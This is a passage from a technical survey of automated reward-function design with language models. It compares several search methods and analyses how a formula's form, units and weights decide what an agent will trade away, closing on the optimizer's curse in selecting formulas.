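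*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a single pool of the five best functions found so far and gives the language model three roles with different prompts. The Explorer looks at two functions from the pool and proposes something deliberately unlike them. The Guardian makes cautious repairs to the best function, such as rescaling a component that outweighs the others. The Evolver combines two functions and adjusts the result. The first round uses no roles. After that, the split of the 16 candidates per round shifts from 12 by the Explorer, 2 by the Guardian and 2 by the Evolver to none by the Explorer and 8 by each of the others.

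On a task where a robot hand turns an object, the Explorer's functions scored 4.9 on average, the Guardian's 18.8 and the Evolver's 17.7. Explorers therefore waste many training runs, but they can find structures that the cautious roles would miss. In one two-handed lifting task, every function in the first round scored zero. An Explorer then found one that worked, a Guardian greatly improved it, and an Evolver produced the best version.

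Chang and colleagues also tested other pool sizes. On a task where a four-legged robot runs, a pool of five gave a score of 7.26 and a pool of 16 gave 3.84. They attributed the lower score to weaker parents, but a single round without any pool or revision gave 4.83. A search that never discards its best function shouldn't end up below its own first round, so chance must explain part of the difference. The score with the pool of 16 also varied widely between runs.

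Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, keep every function in a tree, where each branch records a line of revisions. This is a tree of whole reward functions, not an expression tree. The search decides which branch to extend using Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. Starting at the root, it repeatedly moves to the child with the highest value of

$$\frac{Q - Q_{\min}}{Q_{\max} - Q_{\min}} + \lambda\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\log(N_{\text{parent}}+1)}{N_{\text{child}}}} + \sigma(v)\right)$$

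$Q$ reflects the scores of a function and its descendants, so the first term favours branches that have produced good rewards. $N$ counts visits, and the square root favours branches that the search has rarely tried. The last term contains $v$, the language model's estimate of how likely the function is to produce an expert agent, and $\sigma$ rescales these estimates. Gao and colleagues added this term because early functions for hard tasks often all score close to zero, so $Q$ barely distinguishes them. The weight $\lambda$ shrinks during the search, so the choice depends increasingly on measured results.

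At the chosen branch, the language model makes one of five kinds of edit: it can add or remove components, change their weights, borrow from high-scoring functions elsewhere in the tree, reason from the branch's history, or write a function unlike a sample of existing ones. In a task where two robot hands swing a cup, one edit added a reward for getting close to the handle. A later edit, borrowing from other branches, added a term to steady the cup's rotation, and a third added a term to steady its movement through space.

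Gao and colleagues compared the methods on seven simulated robot tasks, with 80 reward functions per search. They normalised the scores so that an agent trained directly on the task score gets 0 and one trained on the hand-written reward gets 1. With GPT-4o as the language model, RF-Agent averaged 2.68, compared with 2.03 for an automatic version of REvolve and 2.00 for Eureka.

Those averages depend heavily on one task, opening a cabinet with a robot arm. The hand-written reward does little better there than the bare task score (0.11 against 0.04), and dividing by such a small gap turns RF-Agent's 0.79 into a normalised score of more than 10. Without the cabinet task, the averages are about 1.34 for RF-Agent and 1.19 for Eureka. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, they are about 1.25 and 0.83. So the tree search helped the weaker language model considerably and the stronger one only a little.

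The cabinet task also inflates the averages in R2E's main comparison, which Chang and colleagues report as 2.49 for R2E, 2.15 for RF-Agent and 1.46 for Eureka. Without that task, the averages fall to about 1.36, 1.26 and 1.13, and R2E still leads, but by much less.

### Refitting the constants

Language models are better at choosing sensible terms than exact weights, and weights matter, as the thirst penalty showed. R*, a 2025 extension of Eureka, handles the structure and the constants separately. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a quarter of each batch comes from inserting a component of one stored function into another, without calling the language model. This is close to subtree crossover, except that the program moves a whole meaningful component instead of an arbitrary branch.

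To set the constants, the language model writes small critic programs that compare two segments of an agent's behaviour and pick the better one. The method then fits the constants so that the reward agrees with these choices. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of preference:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

$R(A)$ is the total reward for segment $A$. If a critic prefers $A$ to $B$ but the function gives $B$ more reward, the fit changes the constants to reduce the disagreement. Fitting the constants takes far less computation than training a new agent for every value of a constant. The fitted constants therefore reflect the critics' idea of good behaviour, and $F$ can correct a mistaken critic only by scoring the agents that result.

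### People and vision-language models as judges

Eureka needs a fitness score $F$ that a program can calculate. Hazra and colleagues see this as circular, since designers who can write a good $F$ could arguably write a good reward $R$ just as easily. The objection is fair for driving, where good behaviour involves much that people recognise but can't easily define. It overstates the difficulty for tasks with a clear finish, such as pressing a button, where a yes or no is enough for $F$ but not for $R$.

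Hazra and colleagues therefore asked people to compare pairs of 30- to 40-second video clips and choose the better agent. The Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, turns these choices into scores. A reward function gains rating points when its agent wins a comparison, and it gains more for beating a highly rated opponent. The evaluators also ticked boxes for what they liked or wanted improved in the driving, and this feedback went into the language model's next prompt. The ratings serve as $F$, so no one has to write a formula for good driving.

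Human comparisons are slow, and every new reward function needs more of them. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* points out that this largely defeats the purpose of an automated search. Its method replaces most human comparisons with a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. This model describes two clips of racing agents, a language model picks the better agent from the descriptions, and a Bradley–Terry ranking combines the choices. A person comments only on the winner of each round. Before training, a filter also discards candidate reward functions that fit poorly with earlier preferences.

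The robot tasks in *RDA* have instructions that specify how the robot should act as well as what it should achieve, such as "with natural motion, walk to the package and push it with both hands". A robot that kicked the package would still get full marks if it were judged by success rate. RDA's vision-language model splits the instruction into subtasks, and the reward is a weighted sum with one component for each subtask. The model then looks at frames of the trained agent, rates each subtask, and uses the ratings to revise the reward and, if necessary, the list of subtasks.

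With a judge of this kind, $F$ can cover parts of $G$ that are easy to see but difficult to measure. However, it can miss easily measured quantities that a camera doesn't show, such as how hard a robot is pressing on a patient's arm. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* suggests this limitation as a reason RDA gave less consistent results on simulated care and humanoid tasks than on simpler ones. Force sensors or speed readings would help the judge, but then the designers again have to decide which measurements matter.

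### Training the model that proposes formulas

In all these methods, the language model itself stays the same. Earlier results affect its proposals only while they are in its prompt. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, train the proposer instead, so that the results change its weights. Their method is called DERL. (The first version of the paper, from December 2025, had the title *Differentiable Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*.)

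DERL's proposer is a small language model with 0.5 billion parameters. It combines named measurements, $g_1$ to $g_4$, using arithmetic and numerical constants, so its candidates are the kind of formula that genetic programming searches rather than free-form code. A filter restricts its output to measurement names, numbers, operators and brackets.

At each outer step, the proposer writes eight formulas. The inner loop trains a separate agent on each one, using 80% of the training tasks, and the agent's success rate on the other 20% becomes the formula's score $v$. The update to the proposer follows the policy gradient

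$$\nabla_\psi J = \mathbb{E}\big[v(\phi)\,\nabla_\psi \log \pi_\psi(\phi)\big]$$

where $\phi$ is a formula, $\psi$ stands for the proposer's weights and $\pi_\psi(\phi)$ is the probability that the proposer writes that formula. Moving the weights in this direction makes high-scoring formulas more likely. In practice, Cheng and colleagues first subtract the average score of the eight formulas from each score and divide by the standard deviation, so formulas with below-average scores become less likely.

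DERL adjusts its proposer after each step and keeps it, so the proposer's probabilities reflect every formula tried so far. This isn't evolution in the strict sense, because no population of formulas persists from step to step and there are no parents or crossover. The outer loop still evaluates each formula by its agent's score, so $R$, $F$ and $G$ remain distinct.

DERL has two versions. DERL-base starts every agent from the same point and selects the best formula from the last step. DERL-full divides training into rounds and starts each round with the best agent from the previous one. It selects one formula per round, and the final agent trains on these in sequence. To inspect a DERL-full agent's objective, someone has to read all of these formulas (ten in the household tasks), each of which shaped only part of the training.

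#### Household and science tasks

The household tasks come from ALFWorld, a text environment in which the agent types commands to carry out instructions such as "put a watch in the safe". The agent is itself a language model, with 1.5 billion parameters. The first measurement, $g_1$, is 1 if the agent completes the task. The agent also labels its actions with tags such as exploration or planning, and a simple rule checks whether each action fits its tag. The measurements $g_2$, $g_3$ and $g_4$ average these checks over the first, middle and last third of a run.

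One formula that the proposer found was

$$g_1 + g_2 \cdot \frac{g_3}{2} - \frac{g_4}{3}$$

Suppose an agent completes a task in six steps and passes the check on the first, third and fourth. Then $g_2 = 0.5$, $g_3 = 1$ and $g_4 = 0$, and the reward is 1.25. If the agent also passed the check on the last two steps, the reward would fall to about 0.92. A person probably wouldn't write that penalty, and the measurement's name doesn't explain it.

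In the hardest test, the search and training use four task types, and the final evaluation uses two others. The table compares success rates in this test with those on familiar tasks. ScienceWorld is a similar environment with school science tasks. The other methods are training on success alone, training on a plain average of the four measurements, and RLVMR, which has a hand-designed reward for the agent's reasoning steps.

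| Reward | ALFWorld, familiar tasks | ALFWorld, new task types | ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | ScienceWorld, new task types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 76.6% | 29.7% | 21.1% | 10.9% |
| Plain average | 88.1% | 30.5% | 37.9% | 18.0% |
| RLVMR | 89.1% | 56.3% | 46.9% | 26.5% |
| DERL-base | 91.0% | 65.0% | 47.7% | 30.1% |
| DERL-full | 91.8% | 76.4% | 98.2% | 31.3% |

On familiar household tasks, the plain average is nearly as good as DERL-base, and their confidence intervals overlap. On new task types, the average is hardly better than success alone, while DERL-base reaches 65.0% and DERL-full 76.4%. The average and the DERL formulas use the same measurements, so the difference comes from how they combine them. DERL-full's advantage transfers less well in ScienceWorld, where it roughly doubles DERL-base's success rate on familiar tasks but adds only about one percentage point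 on new types.

#### Mathematics

In mathematics, a program can easily check the answer, so the other measurements may do more harm than good. Here $g_1$ is 1 if the answer is correct, $g_2$ if it is in the required box, $g_3$ if the response has markers such as "Step 1", and $g_4$ if the correct answer appears anywhere in the response. Under the plain average, a wrong answer with the box and step markers can score half as much as a perfect response. One of DERL's formulas, $g_1 + 0.5g_2 + 0.1(g_3 + g_4)$, lowers this to about 35%.

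Cheng and colleagues trained agents on MATH, a set of competition problems. Agents rewarded only for correct answers scored 59.1% on the test problems, while those rewarded with the plain average scored 54.9%. DERL-base scored 60.5% and DERL-full 60.9%. So the search mainly avoided the harm done by the plain average, and it improved on rewarding correct answers alone by less than two percentage points.

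#### Is training the proposer worthwhile?

Cheng and colleagues ran three searches with the same measurements on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Each search tried 56 formulas in seven steps. The first was DERL-base, the second was a random search that sampled from the untrained proposer, and the third used GPT-4o. The final agents scored 79.2% with DERL-base, 77.2% with GPT-4o and 76.5% with random search. Rewarding only correct answers gave a score of 75.8%.

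DERL got ahead by improving over successive steps. Its first formulas were the worst of the three, with agents averaging 75.1%, but by the last step the average was 78.3%. GPT-4o began at 76.9% and ended at 77.0%. Its prompt contained only the previous formulas and their scores, without the training records that a Eureka prompt would include. The result is therefore good evidence for training a small proposer, but weaker evidence that this works better than giving a large model detailed feedback.

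Cheng and colleagues also list formulas from the first steps of one ALFWorld search. In the first batch, three of the eight formulas scored zero. Two of them had errors that stopped them from running. The third was

$$\frac{g_1(g_2 - 1)}{2} + \frac{2(g_3+1)(g_4-1)}{3}$$

Since no measurement exceeds 1, neither term can be positive, and completing the task can only lower the reward. The agent trained on this reward never completed a task. By the fourth batch, every formula worked, and the average score had risen from 0.44 to 0.87.

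The best score barely changed, though, going from 0.895 in the first batch to 0.898 in the fourth. In these early steps, the proposer mainly learned to stop writing bad formulas. The scores also can't separate good formulas precisely. The proposer wrote one formula three times in the fourth batch and got 0.875, 0.893 and 0.879. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse, because small random differences among good formulas then affect the proposer about as strongly as the gap between working and failing formulas did at first.

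In another test, Cheng and colleagues reversed the formatting measurement for GSM8K, so that good formatting gave −1 instead of 1. The proposer learned to multiply it by a negative constant, which restored its original direction. The final agent scored 77.8%, which was better than with success alone but no better than the 78.4% it scored when they removed the measurement altogether. DERL could find the right sign because the test left the score $v$ intact, so correct answers still determined which formulas did well. With a reversed score, the search would have learned the wrong sign just as readily.

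All this training takes a lot of compute. DERL-base needed between 40 and 128 inner training runs in the main experiments. On GSM8K, four formulas per step worked as well as eight, which halves the compute needed.

### Comparing the methods on equal budgets

Each of these papers reports that its own method beats earlier ones, but they use different tasks, language models and amounts of training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) introduces BIRD, a benchmark that puts the methods into one program and compares six of them: Eureka, REvolve, R*, RF-Agent, RDA and CARD. CARD writes one reward per round and skips training if the reward fails to rank stored successful runs above failed ones. Claude Opus 5 wrote the rewards for all six methods. Each search trained 40 agents, except CARD's, which trained four. The 21 tasks included moving objects with a robot arm, caring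 for a patient and making a humanoid walk.

REvolve was the best method on every group of tasks except the humanoid ones, where RDA did better. None of the other methods consistently beat another by more than the statistical uncertainty. CARD did worse than the rest, but by less than one might expect given that it had a tenth of the training.

BIRD ran REvolve with the task score in place of human preferences and with three islands instead of the original thirteen, so its result supports keeping a varied population but is not evidence about the value of human judges. The results for the other methods were close, whereas the RF-Agent and R2E papers reported large leads. Much of those leads came from the cabinet task, and RF-Agent's advantage was already smaller with a stronger language model. A search of 40 functions may also be too short for a tree search to show an advantage, since RF-Agent's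 own experiments used 80 or 512.

The second experiment added 30 design choices, one at a time, to Eureka, RDA and CARD on nine tasks. Four clearly helped:

- including the last four turns of the exchange with the language model in its prompt;
- summarising the feedback instead of giving it in full;
- using task success as the fitness score;
- testing the agent as it was when it collected the most reward under its own formula, since agents can get worse later in training.

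The other 26 choices had small or uncertain effects. They included showing the language model the environment's source code, giving it tips on reward design, keeping 16 survivors and dividing the population into two islands. The experiment covered only nine tasks, so it may have failed to detect real benefits from some of these choices, and REvolve's lead suggests that some work better in combination.

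A few simple choices worked well together. The BIRD paper starts from RDA, tests 24 configurations on four robot-arm tasks, and arrives at a version called ERA-U. A second version, ERA-S, differs only in ranking candidates by the reference reward or the task's success signal instead of a vision-language model's rating. ERA-S came first overall and ERA-U second, with or without the tasks used in development. ERA-U never received the benchmark score during its search, yet it scored higher than REvolve, which used that score or the reference reward to choose its functions.

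BIRD also tested whether revising rewards is better than writing many at once. Eureka wrote 16 candidates in total, either all in one round or spread over up to 16 rounds. On seven of ten robot-arm tasks, the number of rounds made little difference. On three tasks that the agents had not mastered, the single round did worst, so feedback seems to help when the first drafts aren't good enough.

Even then, later rounds bring smaller and smaller gains. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* attributes this to the form of the rewards. Most are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly tune the coefficients instead of changing the structure. As further evidence, it reports that the best rewards generally get no closer to the reference reward over the rounds. RF-Agent tries to produce structural changes by instructing the language model to add components or write something different. Without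 such instructions, the model's first drafts largely determine the form of the objective, which is usually a sum in which a large enough gain on one term can offset a loss on another.

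## How does the form of the formula affect what an agent will trade away?

The gain needed to offset a loss depends on a formula's operators as well as its weights. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, give a way to calculate it for indices that rank countries on matters such as competitiveness or sustainability. These indices have the same form as a composite objective.

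Suppose a formula $R$ contains two measurements, $x$ and $y$. The exchange rate of $x$ in terms of $y$ is the amount of $y$ that makes up for losing one unit of $x$. For small changes, it is a ratio of partial derivatives:

$$\frac{\partial R/\partial x}{\partial R/\partial y}$$

A partial derivative is the rate at which $R$ changes when one measurement changes and the other stays fixed.

| Form of $R$ | Exchange rate | Rate at $x = 10$, $y = 20$ |
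|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, $ax + by$ | $a/b$ | $a/b$ |
| Product, $xy$ | $y/x$ | 2 |
| Ratio, $x/y$ | $-y/x$ | −2 |

The minus sign means that the agent makes up for a loss of $x$ by using less of $y$. The rate of this trade is constant under a weighted sum, but under a product or a ratio it depends on how much of each quantity there already is.

In the warehouse, under $d - 2(1+c)$, two more deliveries make up for a collision, however many collisions the cart has had. Under $d/(1+c)$, the number of extra deliveries needed is $d/(1+c)$, using the counts before the collision. A careful cart, with 16 deliveries and no collisions, would need 16 more deliveries to make up for its first collision. A hurried cart, with 20 deliveries and 6 collisions, would need fewer than three to make up for a seventh. Dividing by $1+c$ therefore introduces a value judgement that, for a given number of deliveries,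 another collision matters less the more collisions the cart has already had.

The search tests these trade-off rates only loosely. If the reward is $d - kc$, the cart settles on working briskly for any $k$ between 0.2 and 3, and all these formulas get the same fitness score. They would lead to different behavior if the cart later found a route that gained one delivery for each extra collision. The cart would take that route with $k = 0.25$ but not with $k = 2$. A measurement missing from the formula has a weight of zero, so the agent can give up any amount of it for the smallest gain in one that is included.

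### Ratios and products

An agent can raise a ratio by shrinking the denominator, and the easiest way is often to do less work. Under $d/e$, deliveries per unit of energy, one delivery for one unit scores 1, while ten deliveries for twenty units score 0.5. Adding a constant to the denominator helps. Under $d/(e+k)$, the ten deliveries score higher once $k$ is above about 1.1. But the choice of constant is another value judgement, because it determines how small a job can be and still be worth doing.

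A product has a different weakness, which is that a single zero factor makes the whole reward zero. Suppose the reward is the number of deliveries multiplied by $b$, where $b$ is 1 if the cart returns with charge in its battery and 0 if it doesn't. A cart whose battery runs out in the last minute gets the same reward as one that never left. Once the battery is sure to run out, nothing else the cart does affects its reward, including how it drives. If both factors can be negative, two bad results also produce a positive reward.

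Designers sometimes want a zero on any one term to veto the whole score, but this gives an untrained agent very little to learn from. For the robot arm that has to reach, lift and hold a cube, a product of the three terms stays at zero until the arm manages all of them. A sum rewards reaching from the start of training, but the arm may then just hover beside the cube.

### Units and scales

Munda and Nardo show that a weight in a weighted sum can only be a rate of exchange, which depends on the units, though people usually think of it as the importance of a measurement. In their example, the designers of a sustainability index decide that 100 million euros of GDP make up for a fall of one percentage point in protected species. If they switch to GDP per person in a country of a million people, 100 million euros becomes 100 euros. The ratio of the two weights then has to change from 100 million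 to 100 to express the same judgement.

A change of units can also change what a cart learns to do. Suppose its objective is $d - 0.1e$ and a new sensor reports energy in units a tenth of the size, so each reading is ten times as large. The hurried cart's reward falls from 14.5 to −35, the brisk cart's from 14 to −31 and the careful cart's from 12 to −24. Parking still earns 0, so a cart trained on the new readings parks. Scale also matters in a genetic search because the search draws its constants at random. If energy readings are around 50 and collisions around 1, energy will dominate most of the early formulas that add the two.

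The usual remedy is to normalise the measurements first. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) lists several methods, including min-max scaling, which subtracts the lowest observed value and divides by the range. Normalising removes the units, but the weights then depend on which cases the designers observed.

Suppose the warehouse scales deliveries and collisions this way and subtracts scaled collisions from scaled deliveries with equal weights. If the observed runs are the hurried, brisk and careful ones, deliveries range from 16 to 20 and collisions from 0 to 6. One collision then offsets $4/6$, or about 0.67, of a delivery, and the cart learns to work briskly. Adding one run in which the cart stood idle widens the range of deliveries to 0 to 20. With the same weights, one collision now offsets $20/6$, or about 3.3, deliveries, and the cart learns to work carefully.

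Products avoid part of this problem. If every measurement is positive, a change of units multiplies every candidate's product by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. Subtracting a minimum, as min-max scaling does, can still change the ranking.

Equal weights aren't neutral either. The OECD handbook warns that they can give extra weight to anything an index measures more than once. In DERL's household tasks, three of the four measurements are the same check on the agent's steps, so a plain average gives that check three quarters of the weight. The handbook also compares five ways of weighting the same eight measurements in an index of technological achievement. Finland comes first under all of them, but Norway's place among the 23 countries varies from 5th to 16th.

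### Letting one strength make up for one weakness

Munda and Nardo use "compensability" to mean that a large enough advantage on one measurement can offset a disadvantage on another. How far a formula allows this is easiest to see with two measurements between 0 and 1. One agent scores 0.9 and 0.1, and another scores 0.5 on both.

| Formula | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, $(x+y)/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
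| Geometric mean, $\sqrt{xy}$ | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The arithmetic mean gives the agents the same score. Under the geometric mean, a small gain on the lopsided agent's weak side raises its score nine times as much as the same gain on its strong side. Under the minimum, a gain on the strong side doesn't raise the score at all. The maximum counts only the strong side and gives the lopsided agent 0.9, so it rewards an agent for dropping everything except what it does best.

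The United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Index (HDI) combines life expectancy, schooling and income, each scaled from 0 to 1. According to VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, the programme replaced the arithmetic mean with the geometric mean in 2010 so that the three would no longer be perfect substitutes.

Ravallion, in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, points out that a side effect of the change was to greatly reduce the implicit weight on longevity in poor countries compared with rich ones. The geometric mean gives the most weight to gains in the lowest-scoring component, so gains in life expectancy can count for little where income is very low. If a country scores 0.5 for life expectancy and 0.1 for income, a gain of 0.01 in life expectancy is worth a gain of 0.01 in income under the arithmetic mean, but only 0.002 under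 the geometric mean, because the exchange rate is $0.1/0.5$.

Two pieces published by New York University's Development Research Institute took opposite sides on the new formula. *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010) defended it against critics who had read its exchange rates as the value of a life, arguing that the HDI is an index of capabilities, not a utility function. *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) agreed that perfect substitution had been dubious, but objected that the geometric mean substantially lowered the scores of many countries in sub-Saharan Africa. The paper *Functionings, Capabilities and the 2010 Human Development Index* also largely defends the change, and finds that the competing formulas mostly rank countries alike.

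Neither defence works well for a reward function. An agent does maximise its reward, so the exchange rates determine what it gives up. Formulas that give similar results in ordinary cases can also have different optima, and training searches for the optimum. Suppose a cart divides an hour between sorting and cleaning. Its sorting score is the share of the hour it spends sorting, and its cleaning score is 0.9 times the share it spends cleaning. Under the arithmetic mean, the best plan is to sort for the whole hour and never clean, although cleaning is only slightly less productive. Under the geometric mean, it is half an hour of each. Under the minimum, it is about 28 minutes of sorting and 32 of cleaning.

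What an agent will trade away depends on its options as well as the formula. If each job had diminishing returns, even the arithmetic mean could lead to a fairly equal split.

It also matters when the program applies the formula. A cart that does one job at a time earns a minimum of zero in every minute, however well it divides the hour, so the minimum has to apply to the hourly totals. Even then, a cart that gets a new reward every hour can make up for one terrible hour with several good ones, because training adds up the rewards.

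The OECD handbook considers both the arithmetic and the geometric mean unsuitable when no amount of economic growth should make up for environmental damage. It suggests methods that compare candidates on each measurement separately and consider only which is better, not by how much. These methods let a weight represent a measurement's importance, but a slight advantage counts as much as a huge one. They also produce a ranking of candidates rather than a reward for each step, so they suit the outer loop better than the inner one.

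### Stable formulas

A search over formulas doesn't select for sensible exchange rates as such. Cheng and colleagues looked at what DERL does select for by sorting its formulas for the household tasks into three classes:

- Stable formulas are weighted sums, such as $0.5g_1 + 0.8g_2$, or use division to keep the value within bounds, such as $g_1/(g_2+1)$.
- Unstable formulas are chains of multiplications, such as $g_1(g_2+0.2)g_3$, in which one measurement near zero wipes out the reward.
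- Invalid formulas penalise what they should reward, such as $-(g_1+0.5g_2)$.

Unstable formulas were common early in the search but became much rarer, while stable ones became dominant. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the search produces numerically stable formulas without instructions to do so. In contrast, the prompt for the Evolver in *R^2E* explicitly requires every component of a reward to be numerically stable and physically plausible.

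But a stable formula can still have the wrong exchange rates. In $g_1/(g_2+1)$, for example, $g_1$ is success and $g_2$ is the share of early steps that pass their check. An agent that succeeds gets a reward of 1 if it fails every early check and 0.5 if it passes them all. The unstable example arguably fits the designers' intentions better in one respect, since an agent that fails the task gets nothing. Its value also can't grow without limit, because no measurement exceeds 1 and so the product never exceeds 1.2. Its problem is the veto, which also gives nothing to an agent that succeeds but fails its middle checks.

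A formula from the first batch of one search is stranger still:

$$g_1\Big(g_2 + \frac{2g_3}{3}\Big) + g_4 - 4(g_2 - 1) - 2$$

The formula gives 0.67 to an agent that completes the task and passes every check, but 3 to one that fails the task, fails every early check and passes every late one. Yet the agent trained on this formula completed 89.5% of the validation tasks, the best result in its batch. The highest possible reward, 3.67, goes to an agent that completes the task, fails all the early checks and passes the middle and late ones. The best agent under both the formula and the fitness score is therefore one that succeeds, but the two rank many of the other agents differently. The fitness score counts only successes, so the search did not penalize a formula for rewarding an agent that mislabels its first few actions.

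### Making losses count for more

A sum lets a large enough gain offset any loss, while a minimum ignores everything but the worst result. As a compromise, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, propose formulas that weigh losses more heavily than gains. They argue that a strict minimum becomes too rigid with dozens of objectives, because almost every action makes something slightly worse and doing nothing would usually score best.

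Their main proposal transforms each objective separately and then adds up the results. With a scaling factor of 1, the transformation is

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(x+1) & \text{if } x > 0 \\ 1 - e^{-x} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where zero stands for what would happen if the agent did nothing. Gains bring smaller and smaller increases, while losses grow exponentially. Setting the sum of two transformed objectives to zero gives the price of a loss:

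| Loss on one objective | Gain on another that makes up for it |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 4.6 |
| 2 | about 590 |
| 3 | about 190 million |

Small losses trade almost one for one, as in a plain sum, while a loss of 3 is close to a veto. The choice of units therefore matters even more, because measuring in units a tenth of the size turns a loss of 0.3 into a loss of 3.

Smith and colleagues tested their formulas in four small grid worlds. In one, an agent can reach its goal in six moves by leaving doors open behind it, or in eight by closing them, and it loses 10 points on a separate safety objective for each door left open. They repeated the tests with one objective or the other multiplied by 0.01, 0.1, 10 and 100. They report that the formula above learned faster than the best existing method, which puts safety first up to a fixed threshold. Their approach also has the advantage of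 not needing a threshold, but someone still has to choose the scale of each objective, and the table shows how much that choice matters.

### Aims that resist a single ranking

All these formulas assume that a right exchange rate exists. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that for some aims there may be none. Any reward function puts all outcomes in a total ordering, meaning that of any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equally good. Eckersley draws on theorems from population ethics, many by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, which show that no total ordering can satisfy all of a small set of attractive principles.

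The simplest of these begins with a group of very happy people. It leads to a contradiction in four steps:

1. Make these people slightly happier and add many others whose lives are barely worth living. Everyone added has a life worth living and nobody is worse off, so the result is no worse.
2. Replace this unequal population with an equal one of the same size, in which everyone's life is a little better than the worst-off lives were. If enough people were added in the first step, a principle of aversion to inequality makes this at least as good.
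3. Make everyone in the equal population slightly happier, though their lives are still barely worth living. This is strictly better.
4. According to a principle of quality, some very happy population is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living. Choose that population as the starting point, and it is at least as good as the one from step 3.

The steps form a cycle that ranks a population above itself, so any total ordering must break at least one of the principles.

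A more sophisticated formula doesn't help. Eckersley considers a fixed exchange rate between total and average wellbeing, but objects that a rate which seems right today would make the average practically irrelevant if the population grew much larger. He says soft versions of the minimum have the same problem, as do objectives learned from human feedback if the result is a total ordering.

He proposes building the uncertainty into the objective. One way is to use a partial ordering, which can leave two outcomes incomparable. At least two comparisons in the circle have to stay open, because if only one did, the others would settle it. Another way is to give each comparison a probability. Any correct ordering breaks at least one of the principles in the circle, so their probabilities of being broken add up to at least 1. With four principles, at least one has a probability of 25% or more of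 being broken. An agent could then act only when one option is clearly the most likely to be best, and otherwise ask a person.

The obvious reply is that any agent that acts makes some trade-off. A cart that works quickly instead of carefully accepts one collision in exchange for three deliveries, whether or not that trade is written into a formula. A cart that waits for instructions also makes a trade-off, because it delivers nothing while parked. Eckersley accepts much of this, admitting that no way of acting under a partial ordering is ideal and that an uncertain agent will sometimes violate a principle, if only by doing nothing.

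The reply shows that trade-offs are unavoidable, but it doesn't show that one formula should settle all of them in advance. In hard cases, an agent can instead ask a person who can look at the case to decide the trade-off. For collisions and parcels, though, the theorems give little reason to avoid a formula, because a manager can probably say how many extra deliveries would make up for one collision. Munda and Nardo recommend setting weights with questions of this kind. With $N$ measurements, this takes $N-1$ answers. It is harder than asking people what they find important, but it gives the rates of exchange between measurements that a weighted sum needs.

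### Keeping several candidates

An evolutionary algorithm can also postpone deciding how to trade measurements off against each other by keeping the whole Pareto set instead of ranking candidates by a single score. The Pareto set consists of the candidates that no other candidate dominates. One candidate dominates another if it does at least as well on every measurement and better on at least one.

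If the warehouse measures deliveries and collisions, the hurried, brisk and careful carts are all in the Pareto set. The parked cart isn't, because the careful cart also has no collisions and delivers 16 parcels. If the warehouse also measures energy, the parked cart joins the set because it uses the least. Each added measurement gives a poor candidate another way to avoid being dominated, so with many measurements the set can include almost every candidate. Smith and colleagues note that strict Pareto optimality becomes harder to achieve as the number of objectives grows, and that a system may then have to look for a reasonable compromise.

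Keeping the set also doesn't guarantee the search will find every good candidate. Suppose a cart could make 17 deliveries with 0.5 collisions per hour. No other cart dominates it, but under $d - kc$ it would beat the careful cart only if $k$ were below 2, and the brisk cart only if $k$ were above 4. No weighted sum of deliveries and collisions would train a cart to work this way, so a search limited to such sums can't add it to the set.

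The Pareto set postpones the choice of an exchange rate between collisions and deliveries. The manager can watch the trained carts and compare actual hours of work, which is easier than setting a rate beforehand. But the warehouse still has to put one cart to work, and choosing it implies a rate. A manager who prefers the brisk cart to the careful one accepts one more collision for three more deliveries. A manager who also prefers the brisk cart to the hurried one refuses five more collisions for one more delivery. Together, the two choices put the rate somewhere between 0.2 and 3 deliveries per collision.

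## Can the search find a formula that only suits its own test?

The outer loop can select a formula that is not a good objective, because its only evidence of a formula's quality is a fitness score. The score depends on a few training runs, one learner, particular environments and the code that calculates it. A formula can score highest because those runs happened to go well, or because it suits that learner, those environments or that code.

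### Selection by luck

Suppose a search gives 40 formulas one training run each. A formula's score is $s = q + \varepsilon$, where $q$ is its true quality (the average $F$ it would get over many runs) and $\varepsilon$ is the luck of this run. Suppose $q$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent and each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1.

The variances add, so the scores have variance 2 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$. The largest of 40 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.16. The winning score therefore averages $\sqrt{2} \times 2.16 \approx 3.06$.

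To find how much of this is real, note that $q$ and $\varepsilon$ have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way. On average, each must account for half of any given score, so the winner's true quality averages only 1.53. When the variances differ, the rule is

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}\, s$$

where $\sigma_q^2$ is the variance of true quality and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ that of luck. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. The search also often picks the wrong formula, since the truly best of the 40 has an average quality of 2.16.

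The problem tends to get worse as a search goes on. Later candidates resemble each other more, so $\sigma_q^2$ shrinks while the variance due to luck in training stays about the same. If $\sigma_q^2$ falls to 0.25, the winner scores 2.42 on average, of which only 0.48 is real.

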